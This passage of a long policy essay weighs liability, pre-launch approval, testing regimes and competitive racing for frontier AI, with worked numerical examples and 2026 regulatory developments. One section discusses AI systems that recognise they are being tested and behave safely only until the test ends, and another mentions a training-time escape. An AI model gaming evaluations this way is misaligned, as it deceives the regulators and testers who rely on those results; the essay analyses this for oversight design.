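Ability to pay clearly favours approval, because the developer could pay only 0.5% of the loss. The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours it, since victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease might never trace the harm to a particular AI system. If the developer thought it had only a 50% chance of being sued, its threshold for waiting would rise from 9.1% to about 17%.

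Administrative cost can favour liability, which costs little to run until someone is hurt. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* gives this as a reason to leave very unlikely events to the courts. It is a good reason when millions of products each pose a tiny risk, but developers launch few frontier systems. Administering a review costs far less than the delay it causes, and even a review that cost $1 billion to administer would use up only about 1% of the $101 billion gain.

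Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is generally best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because liability will lead the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires. Liability loses this effect when a party's assets are very small compared with the harm it could cause, and regulation alone then does just as well. This is the case for an AI catastrophe, though liability would still be useful for accidents a developer could pay for.

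### Testing before launch and learning after it

A launch decision also involves how long to test a product and when to withdraw it if it turns out badly. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models testing, launch and withdrawal together.

In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Testing before launch costs money and produces a noisy stream of evidence. After launch, evidence keeps arriving free of charge, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market. A planner who cared about everyone would follow three cutoffs for the chance that the product is good:

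- If the chance falls to the lowest cutoff during testing, abandon the product.
- If it rises to the highest cutoff, launch.
- If it falls to the middle cutoff after launch, withdraw.

Suppose the cutoffs are 30%, 60% and 95%. A product with a 50% chance of being good is too doubtful to keep on sale but still worth testing, because testing it harms nobody.

The planner sets the launch and abandonment cutoffs to maximise:

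value of testing = Ψ × V − (1 − Ψ − ψ) × k / r

Ψ is the chance of reaching the launch cutoff first and ψ is the chance of reaching the abandonment cutoff first, both discounted for the time it takes. V is the product's expected value at launch, k is the yearly cost of testing and r is the discount rate. A higher launch cutoff raises V, since a product that reaches it is more likely to be good, but it also increases spending on tests and delays the benefits.

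A firm in this model earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it launches at once and never withdraws. Liability makes it pay for each day that a bad product is on the market. Full liability, which charges the firm for the whole harm, would make it act exactly as the planner wants if it also received the whole benefit of a good product. If it receives only part of that benefit, full liability makes it abandon and withdraw products too readily and launch too late.

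A smaller payment can still lead the firm to withdraw products when it should, provided the firm bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. In the running example, that payment is $2 trillion. Once the product is on the market, the firm's gains and losses are then proportional to society's. But the firm still pays the full cost of testing and receives only part of its value. It therefore tests too little, and both abandons doubtful products and launches promising ones too early.

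The running example has not yet included the direct cost of tests. Suppose a year of testing costs $20 billion. Society still gains $81 billion by waiting, after that cost. If the developer faced a $2 trillion liability and could somehow pay it, it would gain only $10.1 billion from waiting, before paying for the tests, so it would launch immediately. A government could correct this by paying 90% of the cost of the tests, matching the 90% of the benefit that goes to other people.

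Even with the best liability payment, a firm still abandons and launches products too early. A higher payment delays launches but makes firms abandon more products, while a lower one does the opposite. Henry and colleagues would set it lower for a product that looks doubtful at the start, to encourage testing, and higher for one that looks promising, to discourage an early launch.

### When approval should be lenient

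An approval authority in this model controls launch and withdrawal, but it can't force a firm to continue expensive tests. A firm that receives little of the benefit may abandon a product that society would like it to keep testing. Henry and colleagues found that the authority should then lower its standards for launch and for staying on the market, and should not add liability. If the firm receives most of the benefit, it instead keeps testing products that are no longer worth the effort. The authority should then keep the planner's standards and use liability to discourage the extra testing.

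This affects whether approval should protect a company from later lawsuits. In American courts, the answer has depended on the product. The Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer of an approved medical device in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that approval of a drug and its label did not protect the manufacturer. In the model, protection makes sense only if the benefits to other people are large.

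The developer in the running example captures only a tenth of the benefit, but it doesn't need lenient approval to go ahead with testing. It expects $188.1 billion after a year of testing, so it would hardly give up because the tests cost $20 billion. The main model also assumes that harm builds up gradually, so withdrawing a bad product prevents most of it. That would not be true of a sudden catastrophe.

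Henry and colleagues argue that real regulators are often lenient, as their theory predicts. A drug takes twelve years on average to get from preclinical testing to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated many tests and certificates to manufacturers since 2005, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Two of these aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Regulators may be lenient for bad reasons as well as good ones, so their leniency is weak evidence that they should be lenient.

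### Launches that are costly to undo

Sometimes nobody can learn about a product without launching it. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) studied a regulator in this position, who can either block an activity in advance or allow it and reverse it later at a cost.

Suppose an activity lasts two years and is equally likely to bring society $10 million a year or to cost it $14 million a year. The first year reveals which it is. On average, the activity loses $2 million in that year. If the regulator stops the activity when it proves harmful, the second year is worth $5 million on average, minus half the cost of stopping. The regulator should allow the activity only if stopping it would cost less than $6 million.

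The regulator in this model should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect on society is negative and it is costly enough to reverse. A launch in the running example is worth $1,780 billion on average, so the regulator would allow it even though the catastrophe is irreversible. Requiring approval improves on that outcome only because the authority can demand a test, or a small trial of the kind Guerreiro and colleagues favour.

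The threat of later reversal can deter firms from starting something useful, and a regulator may do better by promising in advance to be lenient. A firm may also deliberately make reversal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a forced separation from WhatsApp harder by starting to integrate it with its own platform. An AI developer could do the same by building its system into hospitals and banks. It could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, after which nobody could recall every copy. An authority that planned to rely on reversal would have to control these steps from the start.

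### Who should look for the harm

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, asked whether firms or regulators should investigate possible harms. A firm divides its resources between developing a product and studying its dangers, so time spent on safety makes successful development less likely. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. Whichever of the two can investigate at lower cost should do most of the investigating. They think this is the regulator for aircraft, because development needs scarce talent and the methods for assessing harm are well established, and the firm for digital platforms.

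However, rules that lead the regulator to make the right decisions give the firm no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown, and a firm that discovers a danger gets only a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products that nobody has studied. A firm could avoid the ban by revealing exactly how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take all its profit. To make firms investigate, a legislature has to accept some wrong decisions by the regulator, such as fines lower than the harm would justify.

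Requiring approval before launch changes this, because a developer can't sell a system without test results. The developer then has a strong reason to test, but it wants the system to pass, so the authority has to control the choice of test, as with a discount on an upfront charge. The authority should also see every result, including those from abandoned tests, because the developer might otherwise repeat a test until the system passed and report only the last result.

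Frontier developers will probably have to do much of the testing because they have the staff, the computing power and the best knowledge of their systems. But they also have other uses for those resources. Figueroa and colleagues cite OpenAI's team on long-term risks, which disbanded without receiving the 20% of the company's computing resources that OpenAI had promised it. Government testers would be more independent and could use classified information, but might lack equipment and expertise. Private testers are a possible compromise if the authority assigns them, since a developer that chose its own tester could prefer a lenient one.

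Ball's proposed voluntary scheme would also use private certifiers, though developers would stay liable for harm from their own use of a model.

### How many mistakes approval can afford

An authority can approve a dangerous system or reject a safe one. In the running example, waiting is worth $1,881 billion to society if every safe system eventually launches. If the authority permanently blocks 5.4% of safe systems, society loses about $101 billion, enough to cancel the entire gain from waiting. An authority that rejects too many safe systems could therefore do more harm than good, even if it never approves a dangerous one.

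The authority can wrongly reject even fewer safe systems if the test misses some dangers. Blocking a safe system permanently loses $1.9 trillion, but delaying it for one extra year loses only another $100 billion. This table shows how many safe systems the authority could wrongly reject before society would be better off with immediate launches.

| Dangerous systems the test catches | Safe systems blocked for good | Safe systems held back one extra year |
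|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 5.4% | all |
| 90% | 4.4% | 83% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 6% |

Developers should therefore be able to repair a rejected system, test it again and appeal. This matters because officials are likely to err towards rejection. The public would blame them for approving a system that caused a catastrophe but might never hear of a medical treatment that a rejected system would have found. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that a regulator will be too cautious if its job is to protect consumers and it ignores firms' profits.

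These limits depend heavily on the chance of danger. If it were 5% instead of 1%, an authority with a perfect test could block about half of all safe systems and still leave society better off. At 0.5%, society would be better off only if the authority made hardly any mistakes.

### Choosing the trigger, the proof and the deadline

**What triggers review.** *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests requiring developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before development begins. Regulators would then follow the system through each stage, as the FDA does with new drugs. Early review could prevent accidents in training, such as the escape that led OpenAI to pause in September 2026. But before training there is no system to test, so regulators can judge little more than the developer's plans for containing it.

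The best evidence is available at public release, but review at that point may come too late because the developer could already be using the system widely internally. A reasonable compromise is to check containment before training and do the main tests before wide internal use or release, whichever comes first. If each of those steps required a separate year of testing, the delay would cost $198 billion and eliminate almost all of the gain.

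**How much proof to require.** Suppose the tests are inconclusive and leave a 3% chance of danger. Launching is then worth $1,340 billion on average. A rule that blocked every system unless its developer could prove the chance of danger was below 0.1% would forgo this value. A rule that allowed every launch unless officials could prove the system was probably dangerous would also be a mistake, because another year of perfect testing would be worth about $500 billion. The authority needs to be able to ask for more evidence. It can then apply society's thresholds from the running example, allowing launch when the chance of danger is below 0.5% if a perfect year-long test is available, or below about 9% if no further test is available.

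Each month that the authority delays a launch costs society about $8 billion in expected benefit, so a short review can be worthwhile even if it misses most dangerous systems. A 30-day test helps society if it catches just 4% of them, but the developer in the running example would volunteer for it only if it caught more than about 80%. If the test's catch rate falls between those figures, it has to be mandatory for society to benefit.

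The rules should also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval would reward developers for supplying information slowly, while automatic rejection would let officials block a launch without giving a reason. One solution is to pause the deadline while the developer owes the authority information, and to require the authority to issue a written decision once it has everything it asked for.

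### Captured regulators and deceptive systems

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies they regulate, or depend on those companies for expertise. If a captured regulator spent a year on each review and then approved everything, society would lose $89 billion, the same as from any year-long delay that produced no information.

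Politicians can misuse approval too. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises the administration, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Published standards and a right to challenge decisions in court would make this harder, though publishing every detail of the tests would help developers train their systems to pass them.

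An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave safely only until the test ends. Suppose a year-long test catches 90% of the dangerous systems that can't recognise it, but half of all dangerous systems can recognise it and always pass. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous systems, and society loses about $4 billion from the wait instead of gaining $82 billion. Repeating the test would help very little, because about nine in ten of the dangerous systems that passed could recognise it.

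An authority that suspects this needs different evidence. It could run tests that closely resemble normal use, or have researchers examine the system's internal workings. It could also approve the system for limited uses and monitor it afterwards. None of these is certain to work, so the authority should be cautious about treating a clean result as proof that a very capable system is safe.

### Whether regulators should wait too

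The option value of waiting can also be an argument against regulation. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators also hold an option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, and that a rule written too early may address the wrong problem. He adds that AI is already regulated, citing more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, along with existing powers to protect consumers and recall products. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention.

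The argument for waiting is strongest for the details of a rule, because nobody yet knows which tests will work best, and a test written into a statute could be obsolete within a year. It is weaker for the power to stop a launch, because a catastrophe is irreversible, while a bad law can be repealed, though perhaps slowly. Waiting also keeps the choice open only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and developers keep launching while legislators wait. Detecting a danger helps little if the first sign of it is a $20 trillion loss.

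An essay promoted by the research institute LawAI uses the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should support "radical efforts to preserve optionality". A legislature could partly satisfy both arguments by creating a power to delay dangerous launches, which would expire after a few years unless renewed, and by letting an agency choose and revise the tests.

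### Approval and disclosure in December 2026

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose information, but few require them to get permission. Disclosure can help a regulator or a court act later, but it doesn't make a developer wait to launch.

- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before release. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. The act also provides for assessments before sale for certain high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, but most providers would assess themselves, and the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone those rules.
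- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The act gives no state body the power to refuse a release.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires disclosure rather than approval.
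- **China.** Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. In practice this works much like approval for public release. But the rules are largely about content, and they exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

US federal law requires no approval either, but the government has influenced several launches. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models to cover,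 using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad release in July. The Center calls this a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

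Both accounts could be accurate, because a government doesn't need formal licensing power if developers fear the consequences of refusing its requests. But a system that relies on such fear might not survive a determined challenge. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. Congress could pass a law to provide that basis. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that requiring approval would be constitutional even if free speech protections cover language models, because the approval procedures would protect developers enough.

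The federal framework has the main strength of an approval requirement, since it has delayed launches by companies far too rich to worry about a fine, but it lacks most of the safeguards. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer that cannot see the standard has trouble working out which extra tests would help meet it. The test in the order also measures only hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could fall outside the framework.

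### Asking a court to stop development

A court can also forbid a risky activity before it harms anyone. On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

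The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order companies to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The complaint identifies five practices, including the development of superintelligence and of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The complaint also quotes the companies' executives warning that their technology could cause a catastrophe. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

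Like approval, a court order doesn't depend on what the developer could pay. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes one precedent for this reasoning, in which a railway objected to mining that might make the ground under its trains subside. The court agreed that damages after a derailment would be inadequate when lives were at stake. But courts rarely issue such orders. The railway could also point to a particular mine and stretch of track, while the nonprofits are asking a judge to stop most of an industry because of harms that experts disagree about. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they themselves have lost money or property, and this requirement could end the case before a judge considers the danger.

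If the nonprofits won, the value of the court's order would depend on whether it could be lifted. A permanent ban on the system in the running example would cost society $1,780 billion on average. An order that lasted only until the system passed a reliable year-long test would gain society $101 billion, but the judge would need someone to choose the test, check the results and decide when the evidence was good enough. An approval authority does that work, and courts lack the staff and equipment for it.

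## Testing the measure against rivals and other countries

So far the developer in the running example has had no rivals, and waiting has cost it only 5% of its profit. Waiting can cost much more when a rival might launch first. Developers who fear this may race, which means launching earlier than they would alone, and a measure that would work on a single developer can then fail.

### What a rival adds to the cost of waiting

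Suppose a rival is ready to launch a similar system, so a developer that waits a year loses customers as well as time. Waiting then costs it 30% of its profit. The developer waits only if the odds of danger are above 0.3 × 200/100, or 0.6, which is a 37.5% chance.

At a 1% chance, launching now is still worth $197 billion to the developer, but waiting is worth only $138.6 billion. This table shows how much more each measure would have to do. The last row assumes the developer loses customers at a steady rate over the year.

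| | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of danger above which the developer waits | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Payment after a catastrophe that makes it wait at 1% | $990 billion | $5.94 trillion |
| Charge for an untested launch that makes it wait at 1% | $8.9 billion | $58.4 billion |
| Near-miss award needed, if near misses follow 5% of launches | $178 billion | $1.17 trillion |
| Longest perfect test it would volunteer for at 1% | 5 weeks | 6 days |

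Society's threshold has not risen, because customers who switch to the rival still get a system. Scaled liability of $2 trillion therefore no longer makes the developer's threshold match society's, and the developer would have to owe $12 trillion instead.

A developer whose launch is worth $197 billion could still pay a $58.4 billion charge, but charging its rival as well does not reduce the amount needed. Suppose both developers plan to wait, and either could take $49.5 billion of expected profit from the other by launching first. It would expect $246.5 billion from launching first and $188.1 billion from waiting, so the charge still has to be $58.4 billion. A rule that forbids both to launch untested systems avoids this problem because neither can take the other's customers by launching early, so waiting again costs each of them 5%.

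### When one developer's wait protects nobody

If the rival will launch today regardless, and the rival's system has the same hidden flaw, society faces a 1% chance of a $20 trillion loss whether or not the developer waits. Waiting would therefore reduce the developer's expected profit by $59.4 billion without protecting anyone.

If a rival's catastrophe would also destroy the developer's assets, the developer expects to lose $1 billion whether it launches or waits, so it would launch unless danger were certain.

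This depends on the two systems having the same flaw. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, two launches carry a 1.99% chance of at least one. If the developer waits, the chance falls to 1%, which avoids $198 billion of expected harm, almost as much as with no rival. Frontier developers build their systems in similar ways, so the harm avoided by waiting is probably somewhere between these two cases. Investigators could learn more by checking how often a flaw in one developer's system also appears in another's.

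If the rival also holds back, the developer's wait avoids $200 billion of expected harm and costs society at most $99 billion. The wait is therefore worthwhile for society if the chance that the rival launches a system with the same flaw is below about 50%.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race between two players to launch artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to launch is the leader and the other is the follower. Write p for the chance that the system is dangerous, V for the value of a safe system and S for the follower's share of that value. I is the cost of launching, and D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. Then:

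leader's payoff = (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

follower's payoff = S(1 − p)V − pD

The expected loss, pD, appears in both lines. A player that lets its rival go first does not escape the catastrophe, so the loss cancels when the player compares leading with following. It prefers to lead if:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

The leader breaks even, compared with nobody launching, if:

V = (I + pD) / ((1 − S)(1 − p))

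Society, which in this model consists of the two players, breaks even if:

V = (I + 2pD) / (1 − p)

Suppose launching costs 100, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The players race once the prize is worth more than 111. The leader breaks even when the prize is worth 222, and society breaks even when it is worth 333.

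If the prize is worth 200, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower expects to lose 100. Each player would rather lead than follow, so they race, although both would lose nothing if neither launched. Tan calls the range of prizes between 111 and 222 the "suicide region". Between 222 and 333, the leader expects a profit, but it is less than the follower expects to lose.

A worse catastrophe does not slow this race. If D doubles to 2,000, the players still race when the prize is worth more than 111, while the leader's break-even point rises to 333 and society's to 556. A higher chance of danger slows the race slightly, because it makes the prize less likely. At a 50% chance, the players' threshold rises to 200. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country avoids war by not striking first, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

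Players who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to race. Suppose a player puts its own chance of disaster at 10% and its rival's at 20%. Letting the rival lead then has an expected loss of 200, and the player would rather lead even if the prize were almost worthless. If both players think they are the safer one, both race, and at least one of them is wrong. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

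### Liability and prize sharing

Tan's first remedy is a payment that falls only on the leader. It does not cancel, because the follower never owes it. The race threshold becomes:

V = (I + p × payment) / (1 − p)

Raising the threshold to society's 333 takes a payment of 2,000, or 2D, where 2 is the number of players. The payment has to cover both players' losses because the leader would suffer its own loss even as the follower, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. If a catastrophe also did 8,000 of harm to everyone else, the payment would have to be 10,000. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but notes that a smaller payment would still raise the threshold.

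The other remedy is to share the prize. The share that brings the players into line with society is:

S = pD / (I + 2pD)

In the example, this is one third. Sharing reduces what the leader wins and what the follower loses by coming second. At a prize of 333, both then expect exactly zero.

Tan bases prize sharing on the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for distributing very large profits from AI. The effect on the race depends on who receives the money. If the leader gave money to the public instead of the follower, it would have to give away two thirds of the prize to have the same effect.

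Sharing too much of the prize can also block good launches. Suppose the players split a prize of 400 equally. A launch would be worth 60 to society, but the leader would lose 20 while the follower gained 80, so each would wait for the other to go first. Tan considers too much sharing acceptable when the alternative is ruin, because society can usually recover from a delay.

In the running example, profit sharing could solve the problem the rival creates but not the original problem. If the rival had to give the developer the profit it gained from the wait, waiting would again cost the developer 5%, and the developer would still launch at a 1% chance of danger. Profit sharing between competitors could also look like a cartel, so lawmakers would probably have to permit it explicitly.

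### Testing Tan's assumptions

In the model, a player that waits becomes the follower because its rival launches at once. Tan defends this assumption by saying the race is already under way. But a player is rarely certain what its rival will do, and if neither launches, neither loses anything.

With a prize of 200, a player who launches loses 20, while one who waits loses 100 if the rival launches and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore launch only if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to launch. If a catastrophe cost each player 2,000 instead of 1,000, this threshold would be 60%, and at 10,000 it would be 92%. A larger shared loss therefore does deter a player who thinks the rival might hold back. Tan does not calculate these thresholds, but they follow from the model's payoffs.

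This also weakens Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself. If the disaster convinced each side that the other had become more cautious, both might wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025. They modeled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

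The model also leaves out the value of the option to wait. Its thresholds compare launching now with following or with nobody launching, and Tan leaves the best launch date to future research. Suppose the prize is 400, so launching now is worth 60 to society. Under Tan's formula for safety research, cutting the danger from 10% to 5% takes 30% more research time. If that took a year and reduced the prize by 5%, launching a year later would be worth 161. A payment of 2D would prevent launches that are worse than no launch, but it would not stop this one from happening too early.

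Tan's text and equation also describe different payments. In the equation, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be dangerous. In the text, the leader posts a deposit before launch and forfeits it if it launches without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. If the leader is certain to lose the deposit, the race threshold is (I + deposit) / (1 − p), and a deposit of 200 raises it to 333. The 200 is not from Tan's paper, which gives only the rule that the deposit equals 2D, or 2,000 here.

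The smaller sum equals the expected harm to both players, so the deposit works like an upfront charge and is much easier to collect than Tan suggests. However, developers get the deposit back once they are certified, so they would race for certification, and the safety of their launches would depend on the certifier's standard.

### Release dates when safety improves with time

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that choose when to release systems that are still improving. After development time t, a system's quality is 1 − e^(−t), as a share of the best possible. In the numerical example, a system's value to customers equals its quality, and its harm to society is the square of the gap between its quality and the best possible. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market. The firms and society discount the future by 10% per unit of time.

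| Rule | Release time | Quality at release | Social welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Credible commitments | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

The minimum standard produces the best outcome for society because neither firm can release a worse system to get ahead. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between no rule and this optimum, but only 18% of the gap in time. The tax helps this much because the earliest improvements remove the most harm, but it falls short of the optimum because the first firm still gets 70% of the market.

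Commitments do nearly as well as the standard if each firm can see and punish a breach. But this result depends on the model's assumption that a safer system is also a better product, which is why even a firm without a rival would choose a release time of 2.40. In the running example, a year of testing adds nothing to what customers will pay, and the developer launches at once even without a rival. Agreements between developers are therefore most promising for dangers that also put customers off. Customers may abandon a system that gives wrong answers, but they might not notice that it could help a stranger build a weapon.

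Qi also found that more competitors lead to earlier releases. Under the model's formula, a third firm would bring the release time forward from 0.38 to 0.17. This assumes the first firm keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has. If three firms instead got 50%, 25% and 25%, they would release at 0.47, later than the two firms in the original example. Qi's finding is therefore a weak reason to tolerate monopolies in AI.

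As evidence of racing, Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks in November 2025. The timing might be a coincidence, or the developers might have received similar new chips at about the same time. Stronger evidence came that December, when OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" and redirected staff and computing power after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests.

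### When a compulsory delay backfires

A regulator might make firms wait for a fixed period between announcing a system and releasing it. Qi argues that this delay makes systems worse. If the delay is 0.19, a firm that wants to release at 0.38 announces at 0.19. If it also has to freeze the system during the review, it releases a system with 17% of the best possible quality instead of 32%.

This argument depends on the freeze, because if the firm could keep improving its system during the review, announcing early would not lower the quality at release. Qi adds that competition must be intense and that the benefits of being first must begin with the announcement.

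Even with a freeze, the result does not follow from Qi's own payoffs. A delay that applies to both firms reduces the values of leading and following by the same proportion. The firms should therefore still announce at 0.38 and release the same system at 0.57, so the review would waste time without making the system worse.

A firm has a much stronger reason to freeze its system early if the delay does not apply to its rival. To match a foreign rival that releases at 0.38, the firm would have to stop improving its own system at 0.19. Fixed delays are therefore most likely to backfire when only one country imposes them.

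Nobody in Qi's model learns anything during the review, but real testers can learn a lot from a frozen system. A regulator can reduce the risk of backfiring by making launch depend on test results instead of on a fixed date.

### Rivals that both hold back

Competition can lead firms to delay research rather than race. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) modeled two firms that can each start research toward the same patent. Only the first firm to succeed gets the patent, whose value changes unpredictably. In some cases, one firm starts early and the other follows later. In others, both can wait longer than a firm without a rival would.

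Each firm holds back because starting would prompt its rival to start too. Suppose research costs $40 million and the patent is worth $100 million today. Next year it will be worth either $160 million or $40 million, with equal probability. If both firms wait and research only if the value rises, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth $20 million to each. If one starts today and the other follows almost immediately, the head start might give the first firm a 55% chance of winning. Starting is then worth $15 million, so the firm waits. With a 65% chance, starting would be worth $25 million, and the firm would start.

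Weeds found that two firms are more likely to both delay when the patent's value is more uncertain and when research is slower to succeed. But even when both would do better by waiting, they may race only because each fears the other will start.

AI developers might hold back for the same reason if rivals could copy a new system within weeks, since the first to launch would gain little. Tan's assumption that a rival always launches immediately rules this out. But the firms in Weeds's model are waiting for a more valuable prize and can lose only their research costs. They would stop waiting when the market looked good, even if no one had shown the system to be safe.

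### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

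The February policy contains two narrower promises to delay, both of which concern highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

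Waiting would lose Anthropic little business in the first case, because no competitor could take its customers. In the second, it would hold back the developer whose safeguards might be the weakest. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, when the pressure to launch early is likely to be strongest. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still choose to pause in that situation (Anthropic 2026).

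Anthropic's argument for continuing is strongest if a competitor's system would have the same flaws as Anthropic's. If the dangers were independent, pausing one of two equally dangerous systems could remove about half the total risk, even if the competitor went ahead. Anthropic also profits from continuing, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of its decision was about safety. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 show that a developer will sometimes stop on its own, at least for a few weeks.

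Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic might not be able to get. A government could help by having independent experts examine every frontier developer's safeguards and publish their conclusions. If every competitor passed, Anthropic's own policy would require it to match them or delay, even if the government had no power to stop a launch. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge all relevant developers and that countries align their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

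### Talks between the United States and China

A race between countries is harder to stop because no court or regulator has authority over both, but governments have more reason than developers to be careful. A country that received 40% of the benefit in the running example and suffered 25% of the loss would want to wait if the chance of danger was above 0.8%, which is close to the 0.5% threshold for the world as a whole.

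In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

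None of these terms would delay a launch. The incident channel could still help if it made each side less afraid that the other was about to launch. In Tan's example with a prize of 200, each player waits if it thinks the chance that the other will launch is below 20%. But a country that was planning to launch could offer the same reassurance, so each side would need a way to check what the other said.

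Tan suggests monitoring the computer hardware that developers use and requiring independent safety audits. This could calm a race early on, when each side could see that the other was far from ready. But near the end, a country that saw its rival about to launch might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize. For the United States and China, that might mean guaranteeing the loser access to the winner's safe system, though each would have to trust the other to keep the promise after winning.

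The United States also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. These limits might give American developers a longer lead, so they would lose less by waiting. The longer lead improves safety only if they use it to test their systems, and the limits could also make China less willing to cooperate.

### What one country can do

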